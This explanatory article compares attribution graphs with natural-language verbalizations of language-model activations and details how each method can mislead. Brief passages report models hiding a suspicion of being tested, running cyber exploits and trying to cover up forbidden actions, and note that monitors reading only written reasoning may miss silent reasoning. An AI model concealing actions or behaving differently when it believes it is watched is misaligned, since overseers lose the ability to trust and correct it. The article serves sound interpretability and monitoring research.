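# Comparing attribution graphs with verbalizations of a language model's activations: what agreement and disagreement show

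## Two ways of reading a model's internal activity

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, computing many intermediate numbers along the way. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers mean. One of its methods, the attribution graph, breaks the computation behind one output into small parts and shows the estimated effect of each part on the others. Another, verbalization, uses a second language model to describe in ordinary text what one set of the numbers contains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a graph method in March 2025 and a verbalization method in May 2026, and its researchers have tried both on the same prompt. How each method works is more settled than what to conclude when the two agree or disagree.

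### Inside a transformer

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model keeps a running list at each token's position, called the residual stream, and each layer of the model in turn reads from this list and adds something to it. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. At the position of "is", the list starts with little more than the word itself, but after the last layer it holds enough information for the model to produce "Austin".

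The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how information about Dallas reaches the position of "is". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. They pass that position's list of numbers through a large set of simple units called neurons and add the result back to the list. An activation is this list at one layer and one token position. A verbalization describes one activation, out of the sixty thousand that a sixty-layer model produces on a thousand-token document.

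Reading an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train another network to describe activations in terms of features. A feature is a learned direction or unit that is active on few inputs and, ideally, stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features by reconstructing each activation from the few features active on it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Anthropic uses to build attribution graphs, learns features that approximate the outputs of the MLP layers.

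*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training does not give these features meanings, so a person or another model has to label them afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active and noting what they share. A label such as "Texas" is therefore a judgement based on a sample of text, and it can fit that sample well but fit new data poorly.

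### Encoded and used

If someone finds "Texas" in an activation partway through the Dallas prompt, the model still may not have used it. An activation *encodes* information if one can recover the information from it. The model *uses* the information if changing it changes what the model does. Researchers usually show encoding with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from activations alone. To show use, they need an intervention, in which they alter an activation or a feature during a run and check whether the output changes.

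Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas example with an intervention. They suppressed the features they had labelled "Texas" and activated "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that an intermediate step about the state affects the answer.

Much encoded information has no such role. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, because the correct procedure for its task, matching nested brackets, is known exactly. Probes could recover three variables: nesting depth, a measure of distance within the nested structure, and which open bracket should close next. Deleting the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention link to the bracket that should close next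 destroyed it. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the first intervention removes directions from the residual stream and the second severs a connection between positions. Still, the first result shows that a probe can recover depth from a model whose performance barely depends on it, at least in the form the probe found.

The same split occurs in language models. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) studied how models represent temporal horizon, roughly whether a text concerns the near or the distant future. Almost none of the attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) that best encoded the horizon were among those whose activity affected the output.

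A failed probe also does not show that a position has no influence on a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. At some middle-layer positions, a probe recovered little about the count, yet replacing the activations there flipped the model's answer. In the final layer, probes easily recovered the count from positions that no longer influenced the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing any information found and checking whether later computation shifts as expected.

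A verbalization describes what an activation encodes, while an attribution graph is a hypothesis about what the model used to reach a particular output. It is only a hypothesis because researchers compute the graph on an imitation of the model, in which CLT features replace the MLP layers.

### One couplet, two outputs

Both methods have been applied to the same rhyming couplet. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model's second line ends in "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reduced to its main path, it looks like this:

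```
"it"            →  rhymes with "it"  →  "rabbit", "habit"  →  say "rabbit"     →  rabbit
(end of line 1)    (line break)         (line break)          (end of line 2)     (output)
```

Each arrow is an estimated positive effect. Each item between the first token and the output is a supernode, a group of features that the researchers judged to have similar meanings. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a last word that fit both rhyme and meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

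Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went back to the couplet with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models: a verbalizer that turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. They took the activation at the same line break. In condensed form, the verbalizer's text amounts to this:

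> This is a limerick or comic poem heading for a punchline. An animal grabs a carrot, and the next line probably brings in a rabbit, such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit" or "For that is the habit of a rabbit". The verse is playful and perhaps for children. It is casual, amateur writing by someone who wants help with rhymes.

"Rabbit" and "habit" appear in both the attribution graph and the verbalization, at the same place in the poem, but the two outputs otherwise hardly overlap. The path in the graph includes nothing about genre or tone, and the verbalization doesn't connect the candidate words to the sound of "grab it", or the line break to the word the model finally wrote.

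The paragraph also contains mistakes. The full version quotes a line about wearing a white jacket that is not in the prompt. It also describes the text as having just ended on "rabbit", when it ended on "grab it". This second mistake makes it harder to treat the paragraph as evidence of a plan, because a claim that the model has just read "rabbit" is not a claim that it is about to write it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their work on the couplet as a replication of the earlier finding. They studied a different model, so their result is some evidence that a second model does something similar, but it does not compare the two methods on the same activation.

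### How the methods differ

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the graph method in full. The table sets it beside the NLA.

| | Attribution graph | NLA verbalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the method decomposes | The computation leading to one output token on one prompt | The content of a single activation |
| Part of the model it reads | The residual stream across layers and positions, through CLT features that imitate the MLP layers; attention patterns stay as the model computed them | The residual stream at one layer (usually about two-thirds of the way up in the Claude models) and one token position |
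| Unit of output | Nodes and weighted edges, with labels added afterwards | Free text, under 500 tokens |
| What training rewards | Matching the MLP outputs with few active features | Text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation |
| Usual causal check | Suppress or swap features in the original model and compare the changes with the graph's edges | Edit the text, rebuild an activation from each version, add the difference to the model's own activation and look for a change in output |

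Neither kind of training rewards true statements in English. A graph's labels are added after training has finished. The point is easier to miss for an NLA because its output is fluent prose, but its training score compares two lists of numbers, so a false sentence lowers the score only if it makes the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the score requires the text to be readable or even related to what the activation contains. They rely on a suitable starting point and a penalty during training to keep the text intelligible.

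The causal checks also test different things. Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the earlier example tests a particular arrow in the graph. "Texas" should weaken and "say a capital" should not, which is roughly what Lindsey and colleagues observed. Editing a verbalization from "rabbit" to "mouse" tests whether the content of the text, put back into the model at that position, can push the output towards a mouse. If it can, the content affects the output, but the test doesn't show how. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA gives a readout at one point and cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model implements.

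### Why the comparison matters now

Attribution graphs take trained people a long time to interpret, while anyone can read a verbalization written as a paragraph. Anthropic emphasizes this advantage in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, its announcement of 7 May 2026, but also warns that the paragraphs can be wrong. Invented details about the prompt are easy to check against the prompt itself, but those about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the text for its themes and try to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

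In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, Anthropic reports that verbalizations showed signs 16% of the time that the model thought it was being tested, although Claude never wrote anything to that effect. Transcripts therefore can't confirm the figure, and attribution graphs are one of the few other sources of evidence that could.

Meanwhile, the field has been moving away from the sort of work that produces attribution graphs. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact.

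One reason is that models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may catch less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in practice, running cyber exploits against real systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

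Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its own move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year before Anthropic did, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic has already used verbalizations in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Verbalizations can be wrong, and the detailed mechanistic work that could check them is no longer the main goal at either company.

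Suppose an investigator has an attribution graph and a verbalization for the same model, prompt and position. If both point to "rabbit", the model may have selected its rhyme in advance, or "rabbit" may just be easy to guess from a poem that mentions a carrot and has a line ending in "grab it". If the verbalization mentions a suspicion of being tested and the graph has no such node, the verbalizer may have generated it with no basis in the activation, the CLT may have no feature for it, or the suspicion may be present in the activation but not affect the next word. The investigator has to work out how much a match or mismatch shows about the model and how much it shows only about the tools.

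## How an attribution graph is built and where it can mislead

Researchers build an attribution graph, which looks like a wiring diagram of a language model, from a stand-in for that model. They adjust the stand-in to one prompt, cut the resulting graph down to a readable size and label its parts by hand. Anyone comparing a graph with a verbalization needs to know which of these stages a given node or arrow depends on. Ameisen and colleagues developed the procedure on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers.

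### Training a stand-in for the MLP layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for each layer of the model. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a learned list of numbers. For a feature in layer 5, the CLT takes the dot product of this vector with the residual stream just before that layer's MLP. If the result exceeds a threshold, the feature is active and the result is its activation. An active feature adds to the predicted output of the MLP in layer 5 and in every later layer, with a separate decoder vector for each. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the main alternative, a feature adds only to the predicted output of its own layer's MLP.

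The reason for letting features reach across layers is redundancy. A concept that stays active through ten layers would tend to get a new PLT feature in each of them, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, while a CLT can represent it once. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

```
loss =  Σ over layers    ‖predicted MLP output − true MLP output‖²
      + λ · Σ over features   tanh( c · ‖decoder‖ · activation )
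```

The first term measures how poorly the CLT reproduces the MLPs' outputs. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the CLT to use few features at a time. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. ‖decoder‖ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

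The replacement model is the original model with every MLP's output replaced by the CLT's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on text where the 18-layer model had predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy tokens. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's about 50% of the time. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, and reported a comparable 59% in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The mismatches arise partly because errors build up across layers. A slightly wrong output in layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, and the CLT was trained only on inputs from the original model.

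### Fitting the stand-in to one prompt

A replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of the harder tokens is a poor basis for explaining any one of them, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's prediction of it, and add that difference back as a constant, called an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. The attention patterns set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the model uses the denominators to rescale the residual stream before passing it to a layer.

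The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms correct for any inaccuracy in the CLT, so the outputs would match however bad the CLT was, and the match is no evidence that its features are the right ones. The error terms are also specific to a single input, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the two models behave identically only on that input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds a similar warning about the frozen denominators, which no longer describe the model if an intervention would have changed them much.

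What freezing buys is linearity. Between one feature and the next there is now nothing but multiplication and addition, so each edge has an exact value:

```
A(s→t)  =  a_s · Σ_ℓ  d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · e_t
```

Here s is the source feature, t is the target feature, and ℓ runs over the layers from the source's layer to the last one before the target.

- a_s is the activation of the source feature on this prompt.
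- d_s(ℓ) is the decoder vector through which the source adds to the residual stream at layer ℓ.
- J(ℓ→t) is a matrix that carries a change at the source's position and layer ℓ to the target's position and layer. It sums over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It leaves out routes through MLPs, because other nodes in the graph account for those.
- e_t is the target's encoder vector. The dot product with it picks out the part of the arriving change that makes the target more or less active.

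The graph's nodes are features, the prompt's tokens, error terms and candidate next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

Suppose a feature receives 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2 from three other features and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 2.0. The share that the graph explains is calculated from absolute values, so that positive and negative inputs don't cancel: 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.4. The error node supplies 0.5 of this 2.4, so about 21% of the feature's input has no description. That part could be one important concept that the CLT never learned or many trivial ones.

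### Two scores for the whole graph

To score a graph, researchers convert every node's inputs into shares in this way, then multiply the shares along each path to the output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of the prompt tokens' influence on the output that passes only through non-error nodes. The completeness score gives more partial credit. It averages the non-error share of each node's inputs, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

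The toy node shows why the replacement and completeness scores differ. If it is the only input to the output, and each of its three source features gets 75% of its own input from tokens and 25% from error nodes, the replacement score multiplies the shares along the path, giving 0.79 × 0.75, or about 59%. Completeness averages the shares instead of multiplying them, so it is higher. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues published for a sentence about patent examiners, the CLT version scores 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while the PLT version scores 0.37 and 0.78.

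Each step in a path can add error, and PLT graphs have longer paths than CLT graphs (an average of 3.7 steps against 2.3 in one published comparison). Part of the CLT's lead in replacement score may therefore come from having fewer steps. That would be a real advantage if the model also took fewer steps, but it would be misleading if the CLT left out steps that the model takes.

A replacement model can also score high while imitating the original poorly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes the replacement score from how closely the replacement model's outputs match the original's, and the two can move in opposite directions. A review of the field by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others describes an attempt to improve transcoders for GPT-2 by training them on the model's final outputs. The KL divergence between the replacement model's outputs and the original's fell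 from 0.33 to 0.20, which means they matched more closely, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Cross-Layer TopK* found that the CLT with the worst reconstruction among four designs ranked second on replacement score. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the leading design. More features give influence more routes that avoid error nodes, so scores are comparable only between graphs with similar numbers of active features.

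A more direct test is to compare the graph with how the original model responds to changes. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on downstream features. The influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The responses diverged quickly over further layers, so a link between nearby layers deserves more trust than a long chain.

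### Pruning, labels and supernodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default pruning keeps the nodes behind roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges behind roughly 98% of the remaining influence, which leaves about a tenth of the nodes. In a graph for an invented acronym, a looser setting kept 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, while the default kept 55 with 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds are arbitrary.

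The published diagrams are smaller still. The researchers leave out parts they consider necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt, and they don't measure how much of the output the final diagram explains. If a concept is missing from a published diagram, it is worth checking the full graph before concluding anything.

An analyst then has to work out what each feature means, and can use the text on which it is most active, the output tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph. Features close to the input or output are usually easy to label, and the more abstract ones in the middle are hard. Few topics allow a thorough check of the labels, but for addition the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature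 "a sum ending in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The two labels put the feature at different steps of the calculation.

Goodfire found a related problem with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. The most influential feature's top examples suggested that it compared years, since it was active before the largest year in a sequence. But its direct effect on the output was to promote end years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Goodfire calculated this effect for the feature in isolation, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the label from the examples doesn't describe what the feature contributes by itself.

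A feature's label can score well on automatic tests because it predicts where the feature will be active, yet reveal nothing that the model has learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on an ordinary GPT-2 and on an untrained one with random weights, and found that labels could score well even for the random model.

Finally, the analyst groups features into supernodes. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but they share one supernode because only the letter D matters for the acronym. Grouping is partly a workaround for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They also put features with several meanings into a supernode if one meaning fits the prompt. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode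 includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

Researchers test labels by intervention, but usually on a whole supernode at once, and only for the arrows in the explanation they want to present. A successful test supports the group's role but doesn't check the labels of its individual members. Researchers never test most of the nodes in a pruned graph, even as part of a group.

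### Graphs that use gradients

Some attribution graphs use SAEs instead of transcoders. An SAE reconstructs the residual stream, so the model's own nonlinear MLP still sits between the features of one layer and those of the next. One can measure a feature's effect by switching it off and running the model again, but this takes a separate run for each feature. To save time, researchers often take the gradient, which is the rate at which the target changes when the feature changes very slightly, and multiply it by the size of the change they care about. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, describe gradient estimates as faster but of lower quality. Edges between transcoder features don't need this estimate, because the transcoder replaces the MLP, and attention and normalization are frozen.

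The effects in a transcoder graph are exact only for the stand-in model, which approximates the original. A gradient through the original MLPs measures effects in the real model, but only approximately, so neither method is simply more accurate.

The target can also be the log-probability of a whole completion rather than a single next token. An investigator can use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affects that target, then rank the features by effect. The ranking may identify a feature for "this is a test" as important to a long answer, but it has no edges between features, so it doesn't show which steps lead from that feature to the answer.

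### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of attribution graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word, because the calculation treats the attention pattern as fixed. Likewise, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

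*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) fills part of this gap by explaining attention scores in terms of features. An attention head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of a vector from the current position (the query) and a vector from the earlier position (the key). If both vectors are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, and researchers can list the pairs that contribute most. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so researchers can tell which heads to examine.

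For "Aunt Sally", one important pair matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded directly when the object and the colour fit together, and others responded when they clashed. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question.

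The number of routes through successive attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two transcoder features, so the researchers switched to SAEs on the residual stream and gradients between adjacent layers. This made attention easier to explain, but the steps through MLPs were no longer linear. The method also can't yet automatically identify why a head did not attend to the other positions, and in the multiple-choice case error nodes hid how the model arrived at "correct answer".

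Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use sparser attention. Across ten pruned graphs, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs then accounted for 90% of the attribution. This result describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

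### Skipped steps

A CLT can reproduce every MLP output and still get the order of events wrong. Ameisen and colleagues report that, for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a PLT graph contains "Copenhagen" features that activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. They write that the CLT is unfaithful to the model's mechanism if the model really works that way.

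Some researchers argue that the sparsity penalty encourages this kind of error. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Joined into one long vector, the nine have a length of √9 = 3, so the feature's penalty is based on 3. Nine separate features, one per layer, would each have a penalty based on 1, for a total of about 9 (ignoring the flattening effect of the tanh). The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes the later layers' results directly than when later features compute them from intermediate ones.

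To test the idea, the researchers built a tiny two-layer network by hand, so they knew how it worked. It takes four inputs a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and detects when both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. The first layer compares the pairs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results. The network fails without that neuron. The researchers then trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT used features in the second layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used none there. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final result directly. A graph built on this CLT would go straight from inputs to answer and omit the second-layer step, which the network needs.

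The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas active features were spread fairly evenly across the layers of a PLT with matching training. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in PLT graphs it built up steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because the two transcoders came from different projects.

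The same researchers looked at how Gemma completes a verb list in the MIT software licence with "sell". The PLT graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active on 11 of 20 newly written lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The CLT graph had no such features and made the completion look like pure memorization. Nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers concede that the extra structure might be an artifact of the PLT. The suppression result makes this less likely, since the features affect the model's grammar on other text too.

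Replies to the argument mostly questioned how much the toy case matters. One critic argued that an unfaithful graph is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new cases, and wanted to see the CLT fail on inputs outside the 16. The proponents answered that two procedures can agree on every input and still differ, as different methods of multiplication do. Another critic pointed out that a single layer could have computed the toy function, and that the licence example might be just one missed feature. In a third reply, someone training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that penalizing each layer's decoder separately, which removes the √9 discount, made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

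That last result is informal, but it is evidence that the discount isn't the main cause. It doesn't explain the skipping or remove it. Predicting behaviour may be enough for some purposes, but it isn't enough for a comparison with a verbalization, where the question is often whether an intermediate thought occurred.

### Features near the cutoff

Graphs contain only features that were active on the prompt, and a feature can be left out because it scored only slightly too low. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each position and set the rest to zero. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, keep 16 of 32,768 features. When an attribution graph is used to predict the effect of an intervention, the prediction assumes that the same 16 features stay selected.

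Across five pairs of SAEs on adjacent layers, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Li scored predictions of the resulting activations on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. On the main pair, the ordinary graph had a median error of 0.739. A version that repeated the selection after the predicted change reduced this to 0.121. With a pair of SAEs that keeps every positive score instead of only the top 16, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075, so most of the error comes from the abrupt cutoff.

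The corrected graph predicted the features better than the ordinary graph did, but it predicted the model's behavior worse. Li fed both sets of predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and compared their effects on its choice between singular and plural verbs. The ordinary graph was off by 0.146 on average and the corrected one by 0.285, which is worse than predicting no change (0.237). When one feature replaces another near the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction error shifts to cancel much of the difference, and the test left that shift out. This suggests that many of the features that switch on or off near the cutoff change the SAE's description more than they change what the model does.

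Li also compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. A graph kept 85% of its strength (measured as squared size) when expressed in another SAE's features, but only 47% when limited to the features that SAE had selected. Restoring the 10% of unselected features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. Two analysts with equally good SAEs could therefore draw noticeably different graphs of the same computation.

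These figures come from small models and SAE graphs, so they don't carry over to Anthropic's CLT graphs. But those CLTs also use thresholds, and a feature that crosses one jumps from zero to a sizeable value. This work doesn't include a comparable measurement for CLTs.

### Gaps in the dictionary

A CLT can only show concepts it has learned features for, and it lacks features for almost everything in some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe one such prompt, a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so a reader can't trace the refusal features further along the graph back to their source. Safety investigations often involve strange prompts like this.

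The features in a dictionary also depend on chance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained pairs of SAEs from different random starting points and looked for matching features. In SAEs with 512 features, 91.8% had a match, compared with 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768. Larger dictionaries cover more, but each fine-grained feature in them is more likely to be specific to one training run.

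Splitting activations into features loses some structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. In the review by several laboratories, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that attribution graphs of addition instead show many lookup-table features, each for particular combinations of inputs. Both descriptions can fit the same outputs, but a verbalization that mentioned a continuous representation of magnitude would look wrong compared with the graph.

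An attribution graph can also mislead by leaving out inactive features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognizes a name. Their inactivity helps explain why the model answers, but a graph of active features omits them unless the analyst adds them.

### Which claims a graph supports

The table takes some claims one might make from a CLT graph for the Dallas prompt, where "Texas" features lead to "Austin".

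| Claim | Support from the graph alone |
| --- | --- |
| Features labelled "Texas" raise the input to features labelled "say Austin" in the local replacement model | Direct: this is what the edge measures, though the labels remain a judgement |
| The original model uses a step about Texas on this prompt | A hypothesis, which needs an intervention on the original model |
| The model uses such a step for cities in general | Very little, since the graph covers one prompt |
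| The model attended to "Dallas" because it needed a location | None, since the attention pattern is frozen |
| If the graph had no "Texas" node, the model would have gone from Dallas to Austin in one step | Weak, since the CLT may have skipped the step |
| The model had no thought about being tested, since no node mentions it | Very weak |

The last claim is the most likely to come up when a graph is compared with a verbalization. Even if the CLT has a feature for such a suspicion, the feature could fall just below its threshold, or pruning could remove it. The suspicion may also affect the output only fifty tokens later. It then has no path to the current output, so a correctly computed graph for the current output will leave it out.

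## How a verbalization is produced

Researchers build an attribution graph from many small measurements and label it afterwards. A model writes a verbalization as finished sentences, so the choices that shape it come earlier, when that model is trained.

### From patching to autoencoders

The first methods for turning activations into text required no training. In Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, researchers copy an activation into a new run of a language model and prompt the model to describe what that position contains. The model hasn't been trained to read activations this way and mostly can't. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, using questions about the gist and details of the text that produced each activation. On a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes scored 0.03 and SelfIE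 0.12. LatentQA, which fine-tunes the reading model on questions with known answers, scored 0.48.

LatentQA's original training questions were about system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) made the training much more varied. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation it is given. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The activation is rescaled to match the vector already at the placeholder, then added to the residual stream there after the oracle's second layer. The training includes questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the activation. The prediction task can use any text because it needs no labels.

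Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know, mostly from the text. Training an NLA doesn't require known answers, because it scores each description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev describes a very similar system, built independently for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and is lukewarm about the results. The descriptions usually had the right topic but read like guesses at the surrounding words. One changed Alice giving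 away apples to Sarah giving away marbles.

### Putting a vector where a word should go

The verbalizer starts as a full copy of the target model, the model under study. Its fixed prompt describes the task, asks for four or five snippets of text about an activation vector, and includes a special token as a placeholder for that vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the token's embedding, the list of numbers that would normally enter the first layer, with the vector. The vector comes from two-thirds of the way up the target model but enters the verbalizer at the first layer.

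The researchers first rescale the activation vector to a fixed length, which in the open models is much greater than that of a typical embedding. They guess that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change and reaches layers whose weights can use it. The verbalizer is sensitive to the chosen length. It then writes its text one token at a time with random sampling, so the same activation can produce different texts.

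The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, then add a vector) turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstructed activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* explains that the map is needed because a model's activations after reading a description are in a different region of activation space from its activations after reading the original text.

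### The warm start

If the verbalizer and reconstructor start as plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has not been trained to take a late-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both a warm start, using ordinary supervised training on a simpler task. They cut passages of text at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token before the cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start alone typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

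For each summary, Claude is instructed to list the four or five features of a passage most useful to a language model for predicting the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". The suggested features include genre, tone and unfinished syntax, and the last item must describe the very end of the passage. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off partway through the name "Joseon", Claude's list includes the formal chronicle style and the need to complete the dynasty's name.

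Claude Opus 4.5 received the passage but not the activation, so its list is an informed guess at what the activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure introduces unknown biases.

The format is still recognizable in the verbalization of the carrot couplet. The text starts with the genre, then describes the casual tone, and ends with the mistaken claim that the line's final token was "rabbit". The format requires a statement about the final token even when that token is hard to identify from the activation. If a verbalization mentions genre and a graph of the same prompt doesn't, the format may account for some of the difference.

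### Training the two halves together

After the warm start, the summaries are no longer needed. At each step the verbalizer writes texts for a batch of activations, the reconstructor turns the texts back into vectors, and the loss is the average squared distance from the originals:

```
loss  =  average over activations h and texts z of   ‖ h − R(z) ‖²
```

Here z is a text that the verbalizer wrote for h, and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produced from it.

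The reconstructor is trained by plain regression. Its input is the text, its target is the original activation, and a gradient step moves its output slightly closer to that target.

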